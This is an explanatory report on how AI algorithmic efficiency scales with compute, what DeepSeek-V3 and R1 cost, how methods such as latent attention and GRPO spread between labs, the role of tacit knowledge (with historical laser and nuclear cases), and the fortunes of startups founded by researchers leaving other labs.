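The other advance whose benefit depends on scale was a better rule for dividing compute between a bigger model and more training text. A 2020 rule put most additional compute into model size. The 2022 Chinchilla rule divides it about equally between the two. This saves little in small runs, but it cuts the compute needed 3.7-fold at the 2023 training scale and, as calculated from a formula, by about twice that factor at 10²³ operations.

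Scale-invariant improvements contribute another factor of 2.6, for a total gain of about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. The two scale-dependent advances account for 88% of this total on a logarithmic scale. In runs of 10¹⁶ operations, all algorithmic progress may amount to only about 20-fold, less than chips improved over a decade.

Algorithms whose advantage grows with scale help large developers more. Suppose one developer has a hundred times as much compute as another and both switch from LSTMs to Transformers. Measured by the LSTM compute needed to reach the same loss, the ratio between them rises from 100 to about 600. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) notes that the usual formula for effective compute holds only if progress is scale-free, meaning that a better algorithm multiplies effective compute by the same factor at every scale.

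The ratio of their actual compute is still 100, however, and a follower that adopts the Transformer can match the leader once it has as much compute as the leader had. The lag also grows if most measured progress comes from running the same methods at ever larger scale, because a developer whose compute doesn't grow then benefits only once, when it adopts the method. Gundlach and colleagues show that this is easy to miss. A series of ever larger modern Transformers seems to gain 63% in efficiency a year when measured against LSTMs, but it has a constant twofold advantage when measured against an ordinary Transformer.

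This result weakens the argument that followers will catch up, which several of the same researchers made in *Meek Models*. Their model gave the leader and the follower the same 2.8-fold yearly gain from algorithms, the rate behind the 22,000-fold estimate. If the follower gained only 1.3-fold a year, roughly the rate at 10¹⁶ operations, the gap in loss would peak after 4.7 years instead of 3.3 and be about twice as wide, though it would still close eventually.

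### How far to trust the extrapolation

The largest models in these experiments had fewer than 30 million weights, but the conclusions are about training runs many thousands of times bigger. Epoch AI criticised an earlier version of the paper for "heroically extrapolating out five orders of magnitude". In the revised paper's sensitivity test, the total gain ranges from 485-fold to 35,860-fold if the difference between the two exponents is 25% larger or smaller, with the loss at 10¹⁶ operations held fixed. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and hardly any time on large LSTMs, so better tuning of LSTMs might narrow the difference.

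Other evidence suggests that the paper understates scale dependence. The paper counts mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only part of the network, as a constant twofold gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites one study that estimates a 7-fold gain at 10²² operations and another that estimates a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰. In both studies the gain grows with compute, but their estimates of its size differ.

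Models can also improve without more training compute. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b does much better than GPT-3 on the MMLU exam, although the two used about the same amount. Epoch AI infers that efficiency at that scale improved 2- to 5-fold a year. Distillation or exam-like training data could explain part of this.

### What 809 models show

Another approach is to compare released models. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compiled scores on MMLU-Pro, the harder version of the exam, for 809 models from October 2022 to March 2025. Their regression splits each score, expressed as log-odds, into the effects of the model's training compute, its release period, the company that made it, and a remainder that they attribute to the individual model. The release period represents progress that all developers share, and the company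 represents proprietary know-how, the "secret sauce" of the title.

Ten times as much compute raised the log-odds by 0.79, enough to take a score from 50% to 69%. Shared progress between the first and last periods raised the log-odds by 0.69, the same gain as using 7.5 times as much compute. That is equivalent to multiplying compute by about 3.5 each year, close to the usual estimate of three.

The table divides two changes into these parts. The first change is the rise in the top score from Meta's Llama 2 70B to OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The second is the change from the first model that scored at least 15% to the smallest model that did so later.

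| Change in log-odds due to | Best model (score rose from 30% to 85%) | Smallest model above 15% (score rose from 17% to 18%) |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Company know-how | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |

Compute explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier, mainly because the compute used for the best models grew about 5,000-fold, while shared algorithmic progress was equivalent to only a 7.5-fold increase. Below the frontier, the compute needed to score 15% fell 50-fold among major developers and nearly 8,000-fold when small developers are included. Better algorithms therefore had little effect on who led, but they greatly reduced the compute needed to reach a level the leaders had already reached.

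The 50-fold figure probably makes the small model, Minitron 4B, look more efficient than it is. Nvidia made it by shrinking and distilling a larger model. Minitron 4B's 10^21.4 operations correspond to only about 100 billion training tokens, so they can't include the compute used to train the larger model.

Estimates of individual companies' know-how have a similar problem. In the regression, Microsoft used compute 60 times as efficiently as small developers, and DeepSeek 2.3 times as efficiently. But Microsoft's models include the Phi series, which Epoch AI mentions as a good example of training on synthetic data (text produced by other models). Efficiency also varied among models from the same company, with those at the 90th percentile getting 41 times as much from their compute as those at the 10th.

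If newer methods favoured large runs, each tenfold increase in compute should have raised scores more in later periods, but Mertens and colleagues found no significant change in their regression. This is consistent with the Transformer result, because the industry had switched to Transformers years before 2022. Among major developers, a tenfold increase raised the log-odds by 1.10 for the smaller half of their models and by only 0.47 for the larger half, so extra compute may help less at larger scales. That comparison is shaky because the compute figures for the leading closed models are outside estimates. Leaving out the models with such estimates didn't change the main findings.

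The data also exclude reasoning models and stop at GPT-4.5, before the shift towards post-training with GPT-5. When Mertens and colleagues added ten reasoning models, compute explained less of the progress at the frontier, though still most of it.

### Later evidence on data and reinforcement learning

Newer estimates are scarce. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) still takes one of its main efficiency rates from the 2012–2023 data. The most useful new experiment comes from the Dwarkesh Podcast, a technology interview programme that also publishes research. Its September 2026 report covers small models trained with the best-known public recipe and text collection of each year from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ operations, better data had cut the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, and better model recipes had cut it 3.7-fold. Multiplying these gives 44-fold,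 but the joint improvement was about 15-fold over the six years, or 1.57-fold a year.

Better data may help small budgets more than large ones. A small model can learn only a limited amount, so each poor page displaces a better one. A large model can learn from more text, and strict filtering can leave it without enough. Forethought cites a study in which the benefit of filtering shrank as scale grew, until using all the data was best. Improvements in model recipes seem to help large budgets more. Many of them save little compute in a small run, but without them a large run would become unstable or run out of memory.

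If algorithms improve 1.57-fold a year and chips 1.3-fold, a developer with a fixed budget would need about six and a half years to make up a hundredfold difference in spending, instead of 3.4. If both budgets grow fourfold a year, a tenfold gap in compute gives a lag of 15 months instead of 11. The best open-weight models trail by about four months, so copying and distillation would have to account for even more of the difference between the calculated and actual lags. The experiment used only published methods and covered only pre-training at a tiny scale, so 1.57 is probably too low for the industry as a whole.

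Nobody has measured how reinforcement learning depends on scale. Forethought expects it to favour large models, because a model learns by trial and error only if some of its attempts succeed, and small models that fail nearly every time have little to learn from. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence so far is only suggestive.

### DeepSeek-V3 as a test case

DeepSeek's V3 model, from December 2024, is the best-known example of a follower achieving more with less computing power. DeepSeek reported that training it took 2.788 million hours on Nvidia's H800 chips. Josephson (2025), *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, compares this with about 30.84 million hours on H100s for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, eleven times as many. Nvidia made the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips, to comply with American export rules.

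Several methods made this possible. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion weights, but it routes each token through only 37 billion of them, so processing a token takes about as much computation as it would in a model one-eighteenth the size. During training, extra components predict several tokens ahead instead of one, which helps the model learn more from the same text. Developers can remove these components after training. DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic with less precise 8-bit numbers, as leading American developers were already doing.

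Multi-head latent attention mainly makes the model cheaper to run. A Transformer stores information about every earlier token in a conversation, which can fill a chip's memory. Latent attention compresses this information by about 93%, according to SemiAnalysis's *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025).

V3 shows that a developer short of chips can find large savings. It is weaker evidence that such savings narrow the gap, because V3's most important methods work best at large scale, as Josephson also believes. Few other developers could use these methods well at first. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* estimated that only three to five other laboratories had successfully carried out many of them. DeepSeek kept building on them, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model that inherits V3's designs and adds a more efficient form of attention.

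### What the $6 million leaves out

Newspapers widely quoted a training cost of under $6 million. That figure, $5.6 million, is the 2.788 million chip-hours multiplied by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. DeepSeek said it excluded earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. It also excludes salaries and the cost of owning the hardware.

Patel and colleagues were confident that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware. They estimated the total cost of its servers at about $1.6 billion, though DeepSeek shared them with High-Flyer, the hedge fund that founded it. They also estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 10,000 H800s. The final training run for V3 would have taken less than 12 days on that many chips. Developing latent attention alone took a team several months.

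If V3's final run took 10% to 23% of research compute, as at other companies, DeepSeek spent about $25 million to $60 million on compute to develop the model. That is far more than the headline figure of $5.6 million but far less than OpenAI was spending. Whichever total is right, $5.6 million is closer to the cost of repeating V3 once the method is known than to the cost of developing it.

### How much compute it takes to find a better method

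Developers with small budgets may be able to find better methods themselves, because many past innovations took little compute to develop. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimates the compute behind the paper that introduced each one. Half of them needed no more operations than training GPT-2, and half needed no more hardware than the equivalent of eight H100 chips. Nine of the 36 needed a negligible number of operations because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation and required no full training run. Even the Transformer, by far the most valuable scale-dependent method, came from experiments on a single machine with eight chips.

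Barnett's count understates the total compute that experiments use, because it covers only published papers. It leaves out failed ideas and much of the later work of checking that a method holds up at scale. Gundlach and colleagues warn that some methods may look useless, or even harmful, in small experiments and prove valuable only in large ones. A developer that can't run large experiments would miss them, at least until somebody else publishes the result. Josephson gives the example of multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs. Its benefits weren't obvious on the small models of 2019, but it became important as models grew.

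MiniMax's high share of spending on final runs is weaker evidence that copying reduces the need for experiments than it first seemed, because about 40% of its final-run compute went to one video model, Hailuo 02. Denain and Wu estimate that the share is about 12% without the Hailuo models, similar to Zhipu's and OpenAI's, though they call this a lower bound. They add that chips tend to sit idle more often during experiments than during final runs, so final runs probably account for a larger share of operations than of spending at all three companies.

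Developing a new method also takes more compute each year. Among innovations that needed a significant amount, Barnett found that compute use grew about 2.5-fold a year, while compute per dollar grew only 1.3-fold. The cost of such an innovation has therefore nearly doubled every year. If the trend continues, the typical one in 2028 will need hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s. Renting that many for a year, at the $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour that Denain and Wu assume, would cost $13 million to $26 million, several times the price of V3's final run.

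## How techniques spread through publication and imitation

Few developers can afford the rising cost of finding new methods, so most rely on methods that others have developed. A paper or technical report explains a method and usually gives some evidence that it helps. Published weights and code let anyone inspect and run a model, though they reveal little about its training data. Even a company that discloses nothing about its methods shows competitors that a result is possible, and they can try to work out how it was done.

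Rival developers already share many techniques. Barnett traced 36 methods in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 to the papers that introduced them. When DeepSeek became famous in January 2025, Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, wrote that it had built new ideas "on top of other people's work", according to Entrepreneur's *OpenAI Says AI Industry Disruptor DeepSeek May Have Copied Its Work*.

### Two methods that DeepSeek published

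DeepSeek introduced multi-head latent attention in mid-2024 with its V2 model. The method saves memory by compressing what a Transformer stores about earlier tokens, but expanding it again takes extra arithmetic. Ege Erdil of Epoch AI calculates that attention needs about as much arithmetic as the rest of the model once a text reaches 5,000 tokens in DeepSeek's V3, compared with about 50,000 tokens in Llama 3 70B.

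DeepSeek kept latent attention in V3, but Raschka notes that V3's design became widely known only after DeepSeek released R1, the reasoning model built on it, in January 2025. Moonshot then scaled up the V3 design for Kimi K2, and the French developer Mistral adopted it for Mistral Large 3. Zhipu switched to latent attention with GLM-5 in February 2026 (Raschka 2026, *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs*). GLM-5 also uses DeepSeek's sparse attention, which computes attention over only a selection of earlier tokens.

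Raschka's *Attention Mechanism Distribution* covers 101 model designs, and 24 of them use latent attention. Five of those are DeepSeek's, and the other 19 come from eight other developers, none of them American. Sixty-five of the designs use grouped-query attention or related methods, which save memory by making parts of the attention calculation share stored information.

Colleagues have told Raschka that latent attention works well only in models with more than about 100 billion weights. The Indian developer Sarvam used grouped-query attention in its 30-billion-weight model and latent attention in its 105-billion-weight one. So a developer that can afford to train only small models may gain little from latent attention, even though DeepSeek published it.

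The other method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), is a form of reinforcement learning that DeepSeek researchers published in 2024. The model writes a group of answers to each question, and software or another model scores them. The training procedure then makes the better answers in the group more likely and the worse ones less likely, according to

advantage of an answer = (its reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

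Suppose a model training with GRPO writes 16 answers to a question, and four are correct. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. A lab copying GRPO therefore needs a fairly capable model before it can make much use of the technique.

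GRPO simplifies PPO, a method that OpenAI researchers published in 2017. PPO usually needs a second model, the critic, to estimate how good an answer is, whereas GRPO uses the group average. Mistral adopted GRPO for its Magistral reasoning model in June 2025 and made its own changes, described in *Magistral* (2025). Mistral dropped a penalty that required keeping an extra copy of the model, because the benefit didn't justify the extra compute. It also found that a standard limit on each update held back rare but useful reasoning steps.

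Mistral reused its revised recipe for *Ministral 3* (2026), first on mathematics, code and visual reasoning and then on general requests. In the second stage, another model checked each answer against a list of criteria, and the reward was the fraction of criteria the answer met. Other researchers have adapted GRPO to image generators, and *MGPO* (2026) lists five such variants from 2025 and 2026.

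### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI announced o1-preview on 12 September 2024 and kept the model's full reasoning secret. DeepSeek released its own preview that November and R1 on 20 January 2025, 130 days after OpenAI's announcement. By then OpenAI had also released the full o1, which beat R1 on only six of the 11 benchmarks DeepSeek reported. Erdil thinks o1 was still somewhat better overall, since developers tend to publish flattering results. On SemiAnalysis's tests, no open-weight model matched o1-preview until an updated R1 did, 8.5 months after o1-preview came out.

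*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the method in detail. DeepSeek started with the pre-trained version of V3 and trained it with GRPO, rewarding the model when its final answer was correct or its code passed tests. During training, the model's score on the AIME mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages, so DeepSeek added a few thousand readable examples and further rounds of training to produce R1.

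Erdil estimates that pre-training V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations (six for each of 37 billion active weights and 14.8 trillion tokens). The main round of reinforcement learning took another 6 × 10²³ by Erdil's estimate, or about $1 million. That estimate assumes 8,000 steps with 1,024 questions each and 64 answers per question, or about 524 million answers. The fuller account in *DeepSeek-R1* gives 10,400 steps with 32 questions each and 16 answers per question, or about 5.3 million answers. DeepSeek eventually put R1's training cost at $294,000 on 512 H800 chips, excluding V3, according to Gizmodo's *We Finally Know How Much It Cost to Train China's Astonishing DeepSeek*. Whichever figure is right, reinforcement learning added little to the total.

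Epoch AI speculatively estimates that o1 took 4 × 10²⁵ operations to train, ten times its estimate of 4 × 10²⁴ for R1. For o1, it assumes that OpenAI started from GPT-4o and used relatively little compute on post-training. If so, the tenfold difference comes almost entirely from the base models, GPT-4o and V3, and doesn't show that DeepSeek copied the reasoning method with a tenth of the compute. Erdil points out that DeepSeek had developed most of the ingredients during 2024, and that most of the difficulty was in getting a good, cheap base model.

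OpenAI's main contribution to R1 may have been to show that the approach worked. A post on the blog sriramk compares this to the four-minute mile. Roger Bannister was the first to run one, in 1954, and five more people did so in the next two years. The post attributes the clustering of leading models to competitive pressure, a shared pool of ideas and similar access to money and computers. Similar access hardly applies to a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute, so it can't explain why DeepSeek was so close.

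Distillation makes it harder to tell whether a follower has reproduced a method, because it transfers a model's answers and patterns of reasoning but not the training procedure that produced them. Before R1's last round of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek fine-tuned V3 on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning written by an earlier version. Erdil concludes that a limited amount of such data can turn a base model into a competent reasoner, so a follower could get similar scores by reconstructing the method or by collecting a rival's outputs. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, but Fortune (2025) noted that he gave no details. Lewis Tunstall, a researcher quoted in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, couldn't rule it out but thought other laboratories'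 replications showed that DeepSeek's recipe probably didn't need OpenAI's outputs.

### AlphaFold 2 and RoseTTAFold

An earlier case involved a university. AlphaFold 2, from Google-owned DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. In late 2020 it easily won CASP14, a competition to predict protein structures that haven't been published yet. DeepMind presented the main ideas at the competition's conference but not the exact architecture, the training objectives or many of the training techniques.

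Baek, DiMaio and colleagues (2021) describe their reconstruction of DeepMind's method in *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network*. They tried different combinations of five ideas from DeepMind's presentation, such as using attention and training the whole network from sequence to final coordinates. Their first successful network passed information between the protein's sequence and a map of distances between its parts. Adding a third track for the three-dimensional coordinates improved the predictions further. From May 2021 the resulting program, RoseTTAFold, outperformed every other server in a continuous blind test of newly solved structures.

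Baek and colleagues published RoseTTAFold on 15 July 2021, about seven months after the conference where DeepMind presented AlphaFold 2. By Epoch AI's reading of a chart, RoseTTAFold scored 80% on a measure of how closely predicted protein shapes match real ones, while AlphaFold 2 scored 90%. RoseTTAFold used perhaps half as much training compute, 1.4 × 10²¹ operations against 3 × 10²¹. Baek and colleagues suggest that limited hardware could explain part of the shortfall in accuracy, because it restricted the size of the models they could try.

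This is good evidence that experts can come close to matching a method from an outline. It is weaker evidence about universities in general, because the group had already placed second at CASP14. DeepMind published its full method on the same day as RoseTTAFold, so nobody knows how long the group would have needed to close the remaining ten-point gap on its own.

### Leading companies publish less

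DeepMind might be less open about its research today. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and that researchers often had to persuade several colleagues before publishing. The newspaper spoke to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). One of the researchers said, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now," in a passage reproduced in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025).

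Other companies have also become less open. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 13 companies out of 100 on what they disclose, and the average was 40, down from 58 a year earlier. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports that Meta fell from 60 to 31 after publishing no technical report for Llama 4, and Mistral fell from 55 to 18. The index's criteria changed between the two editions, and the scores also cover matters such as energy use, so they measure secrecy about methods only loosely.

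Companies disclose less about their training data and training compute than about most other subjects. Only IBM gave enough detail for outsiders to reproduce its training data. DeepSeek and Alibaba publish their models' weights, but both scored in the bottom half for disclosure. A follower can copy the design of a DeepSeek model exactly without knowing what data DeepSeek trained it on, and better data may account for much of the progress in efficiency, as it did in the Dwarkesh Podcast's experiment.

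### How long a secret lasts

OpenAI's reasoning method stayed exclusive for about four months after the company announced o1-preview, and possibly for much less. Anson Ho of Epoch AI has heard, only by word of mouth, that Anthropic rebuilt it within about two weeks. OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, so its real head start was longer. An outline of AlphaFold 2 was enough for researchers to nearly reproduce it in seven months. Erdil's best guess in early 2025 was that DeepSeek trailed the leading American companies by about six months in overall software efficiency. These figures are all fairly close to the length of DeepMind's embargo.

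Lists of formerly secret techniques probably understate how long secrets can last, because they cover only methods that outsiders knew about. A useful technique that no competitor suspects won't appear in them. Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get* argues that AI companies don't have much "secret sauce", since open-weight models are not far behind despite having less compute and worse data. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect, because distillation could keep open models close even if the leaders had important secrets.

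Publishing a method doesn't necessarily make it spread faster. Zhipu adopted latent attention about 20 months after it became public, while DeepSeek reproduced OpenAI's undisclosed reasoning method in four months. Competitors have a strong reason to work out a method with an obvious and large benefit, but they can leave one that saves some memory until they design their next model.

### Whether copying helps followers more

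Copying can remove a follower's disadvantage in methods but not its disadvantage in compute. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the leader has *k* times the follower's compute, algorithmic efficiency grows threefold a year and effective compute grows by *G* = 12. Suppose also that the leader makes every improvement and the follower gets each one *d* months late. The lag in months is then

lag = 12 × ln k ÷ ln G + d × ln 3 ÷ ln G

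Each month of secrecy adds about 0.44 months (ln 3 ÷ ln 12) to the lag. With a tenfold gap in compute and six months of secrecy, the lag is about 14 months instead of 11, so publishing everything immediately would save the follower less than three months. This probably overstates what followers lose to secrecy in ordinary times, because they also invent methods of their own. Secrecy about a breakthrough such as reasoning can matter much more for a while, because the breakthrough brings a large gain all at once.

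Leaders can copy followers too, but there is little direct evidence of how much they do, because the designs of their best models are secret. In Raschka's list, the open models from OpenAI and Google use grouped-query attention rather than DeepSeek's latent attention, but most of them are too small to benefit from switching. Ho relies on more general reasons, such as the ease of copying an open model. He also cites an economic study in which a 10% rise in research spending by firms working on similar technology raised a company's own market value by 2–3%. That benefit is real but far too small to offset a tenfold difference in compute.

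The need for a new training run slows the spread of some methods more than others. Latent attention changes the network itself, so a developer would normally wait for its next pre-training run to adopt it, and Ho assumes such a run takes about three months. *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026) describes a partial workaround called TransMLA, which approximately converts a trained model from grouped-query to latent attention, though the model loses some performance even after further fine-tuning.

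GRPO changes only post-training, so a developer can apply it to a model it already has. At $2 per chip-hour, R1's $294,000 would have paid for about 12 days on 512 chips. A follower with a good base model can therefore copy such a method in weeks once it knows the details, though it still has to pay for the experiments needed to get the method working. Leaders can move just as fast, and if the rumour about Anthropic is true, it copied o1 long before DeepSeek did.

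## How researchers who change jobs carry knowledge with them

Getting a published method such as GRPO to work still takes experiments, and papers leave out much of what makes those experiments succeed. Researchers learn it on the job and take it with them when they change employers. This is *tacit knowledge*, which people acquire by practice and find hard to pass on in writing. The idea comes from the chemist Michael Polanyi, who observed in the mid-20th century that "we can know more than we can tell".

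*Learning to build the bomb*, in Physics Today, quotes the usual definition of explicit knowledge as "information or instructions that can be formulated in words or symbols". A document or computer file can carry it to anyone. Tacit knowledge, its opposite, includes things that nobody can write down and things that nobody has bothered to write down yet. Only the first kind is a lasting obstacle to followers.

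### Lasers and bombs

*The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) traced how British laboratories learned to build the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory had the first one running in 1968 and announced it in 1970. The equipment cost £500 to £2,000, and someone who had built a simple version could build another in a few days. Yet Collins, a sociologist, found nobody who had succeeded using written sources alone, though several had tried. Laboratories learned by visiting or telephoning people with a working laser, or by hiring someone who knew how to build one. Four of the 12 links he drew between laboratories involved someone moving long-term.

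In a Physics Today *Q&A*, Collins later described one obstacle to building the laser. Someone working from the circuit diagram would naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, but then the wire to the top electrode would be too long for the laser to work. People who had visited a working laboratory knew to mount the capacitor on a frame close to the electrode.

Experts could also pass on the wrong lesson. One laboratory gave others equations for the shape of the electrodes and left them with the impression that the shape had to be extremely precise. One group found such electrodes impossible to make. Two other groups built working lasers without that precision, one by filing the electrodes roughly to shape and the other, an American group, by using lengths of aluminium banister rail.

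Some of the omissions in the laser papers were deliberate. The laboratories were competing, and several scientists answered visitors' questions without volunteering anything more. One said he had always told "the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". The case is therefore only partly evidence that written instructions are insufficient, since rivals also wrote poor ones. But secrecy doesn't explain all the gaps, because the laser's inventors didn't fully understand it themselves.

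Know-how can take much longer to spread when few people have it. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, Collins (2001) reports that Western scientists needed about 20 years to repeat a Russian measurement of the quality of sapphire crystals, and attributes at least some of the delay to a lack of tacit knowledge.

Nuclear weapons are a closer comparison with frontier AI because they need large organisations and a lot of money. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue that if designers stopped work and trained no successors, a later generation would have to reinvent the bomb rather than copy it. In a newspaper summary, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, they point out that the Soviet Union received a detailed description of the American design in June 1945 and still took four years to copy it,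 slightly longer than the Americans had taken to make the original. The Soviet Union also had to produce plutonium in a country devastated by war, so it is hard to say how much of the delay came from missing skills.

A better-controlled case comes from the United States. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Dennis describes how designers at the new Livermore laboratory had all the written knowledge of the older one at Los Alamos, but their first two tests still failed. They were also trying unfamiliar designs, which probably contributed to the failures. Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge makes a programme slower, more expensive and more likely to fail early on, but probably doesn't stop it.

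Tacit knowledge also becomes easier to buy over time. Early builders of the cyclotron, a type of particle accelerator, often had to hire a student of its inventor, but companies now sell accelerators to industry. The polymerase chain reaction, which copies DNA, once depended on a technician with "golden hands" in each laboratory, but any trained user of the right machine can now run it.

### What it consists of in AI

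Training a large model requires at least three kinds of practical skill. The most basic is running a large cluster of chips, because with thousands of chips some are always failing. In 2021 Meta spent about two months training OPT-175B, its equivalent of GPT-3, on 992 chips. Its engineers restarted the run by hand at least 35 times and took more than 100 machines out of service. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 chips, it counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Engineers had to intervene significantly only three times, because Meta had built much of their skill into software that handled the rest.

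Debugging is harder to automate. If the loss jumps in the sixth week of a run, the cause could be a faulty chip, a bad batch of data or an unstable setting. The team has to decide whether to wait, go back to an earlier copy of the model or change the settings. A wrong guess can waste weeks of compute on thousands of chips, and very few people have had the chance to learn from such mistakes.

The third skill is judging from small experiments which methods will work at large scale. Some methods, such as multi-query attention, look useless in small runs but become valuable in big ones, and others do the opposite. A developer can't test every idea at full scale, so it relies on people who have seen many ideas succeed or fail. This resembles the judgement of nuclear weapons designers, which Dennis says takes an excellent astrophysicist about ten years to acquire. The United States had only about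 50 such designers at the height of the Cold War.

AI has begun to take over some of this work. Mirendil, a start-up that automates AI research, says one of its researchers trained a coding model from scratch with the help of AI agents. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Mirendil raises $1 billion to automate AI research* (2026), the agents carried out the experiments, and the human's part was to pick promising ideas and judge whether the results were reliable. If that division of labour becomes common, a new developer will need fewer experienced engineers but will still need someone with good judgement.

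### Companies that former employees founded

One experienced recruit can be enough to get a cyclotron running. New AI developers usually start with several experienced recruits, but their results have varied widely.

| Developer | Where its founders came from | Early funding | First model of its own | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (2021) | OpenAI | $124 million | Claude, publicly released after about two years | One of the two leaders in coding agents in 2026 |
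| Mistral (2023) | Google DeepMind and Meta | €105 million | Mistral 7B, after five months | A follower with much less compute than the leaders |
| Inflection (2022) | DeepMind and LinkedIn | $1.3 billion in 2023 | Inflection-1, after about a year | Microsoft hired most of its staff in 2024 |
| Adept (2022) | OpenAI and Google | $415 million by 2023 | Small models in 2023 | Amazon hired its chief executive and many others in 2024 |
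| Safe Superintelligence (2024) | OpenAI and an investor formerly at Apple | $1 billion | None by the end of 2025 | Lost a co-founder to Meta |
| Reflection AI (2024) | Google DeepMind | $130 million, then $2 billion | No large model by the end of 2025 | Set out to build an American open-weight rival to DeepSeek |
| Thinking Machines Lab (2025) | Mostly OpenAI | $2 billion | Inkling, after 17 months | Sought another $5–6 billion while losing staff |

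Anthropic is the clearest case of researchers leaving one lab to start another that reached the frontier. Its founders included researchers who had led OpenAI's papers on GPT-3 and scaling laws, so they had unusually direct experience of large-scale training. They also left while a startup could still afford such training. GPT-3 had cost about $4.6 million to train, so Anthropic's first $124 million would have paid for about 27 such runs. Anthropic later needed billions from Amazon and Google to stay at the frontier. *Anthropic Files for IPO* (Dominguez and Tottman, 2026) reports that it had filed to list its shares on Nasdaq by October 2026.

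Mistral's €105 million, about $113 million, bought much less than the same amount had two years earlier, and was roughly what GPT-4 alone reportedly cost to train. Mistral's founders, two of whom had worked on Meta's Llama models, started with a small model instead. Within five months they had produced one of the best models of its size, which is good evidence that experienced people can start quickly. Mistral has since remained a follower, and its Large 3 model uses DeepSeek's V3 design, so it still depends on other developers' methods despite its founders' experience.

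Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* is the most informative recent case. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, started the company in February 2025 with several OpenAI colleagues. In July 2026 it released Inkling, an open-weight model that it had trained from scratch on 45 trillion tokens. The model has 975 billion weights, of which 41 billion are active for each token. By the rule of six operations per active weight per token, training took about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, a little over three times as many as DeepSeek-V3's pre-training.

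Thinking Machines Lab acknowledges that Inkling is not the strongest model, open or closed. On Design Arena, where people compare web applications without knowing which model built them, Inkling scored 1257, compared with 1260 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 1329 for Claude Fable 5. That is impressive for a first model, though the test is narrow and Inkling ranked below the Chinese open-weight model GLM 5.2. By December, the best American open-weight model came from Amazon, not Thinking Machines or Reflection AI.

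Thinking Machines was losing the people who had built its reputation. Three of its co-founders left within months of each other: Andrew Tulloch went to Meta in October 2025, and Barret Zoph and Luke Metz returned to OpenAI three months later. Constantin (2026) reports in *Lilian Weng leaves Thinking Machines, rejoins OpenAI in days* that Weng, another co-founder, resigned in July 2026 because of stress and illness, and that OpenAI confirmed her return the next day. Стаценко (2026) reports in *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд* that a third of the team had left by November, some of them for Meta.

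Investors were undeterred. In September, Dina (2026) reported in *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise* that the company was discussing a round of $5–6 billion at a valuation of at least $40 billion, up from $12 billion a year earlier. The details came from an existing investor briefing its own backers, and they describe negotiations, not a finished deal. Nvidia would supply about half of the money, much of which would presumably be spent on Nvidia's chips, so Nvidia would also be financing a customer.

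Some companies lost their independence even after building a good model. In March 2024 Inflection announced a model that it said came close to GPT-4 with 40% of the training compute. Less than two weeks later, two of its three founders and most of its staff joined Microsoft, which reportedly paid about $650 million, mainly to license Inflection's models. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept that June. Such deals let a larger company take on a team without a formal merger. Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever founded after leaving OpenAI, stayed independent after a similar approach from Meta in 2025, but Meta still hired its chief executive, Daniel Gross.

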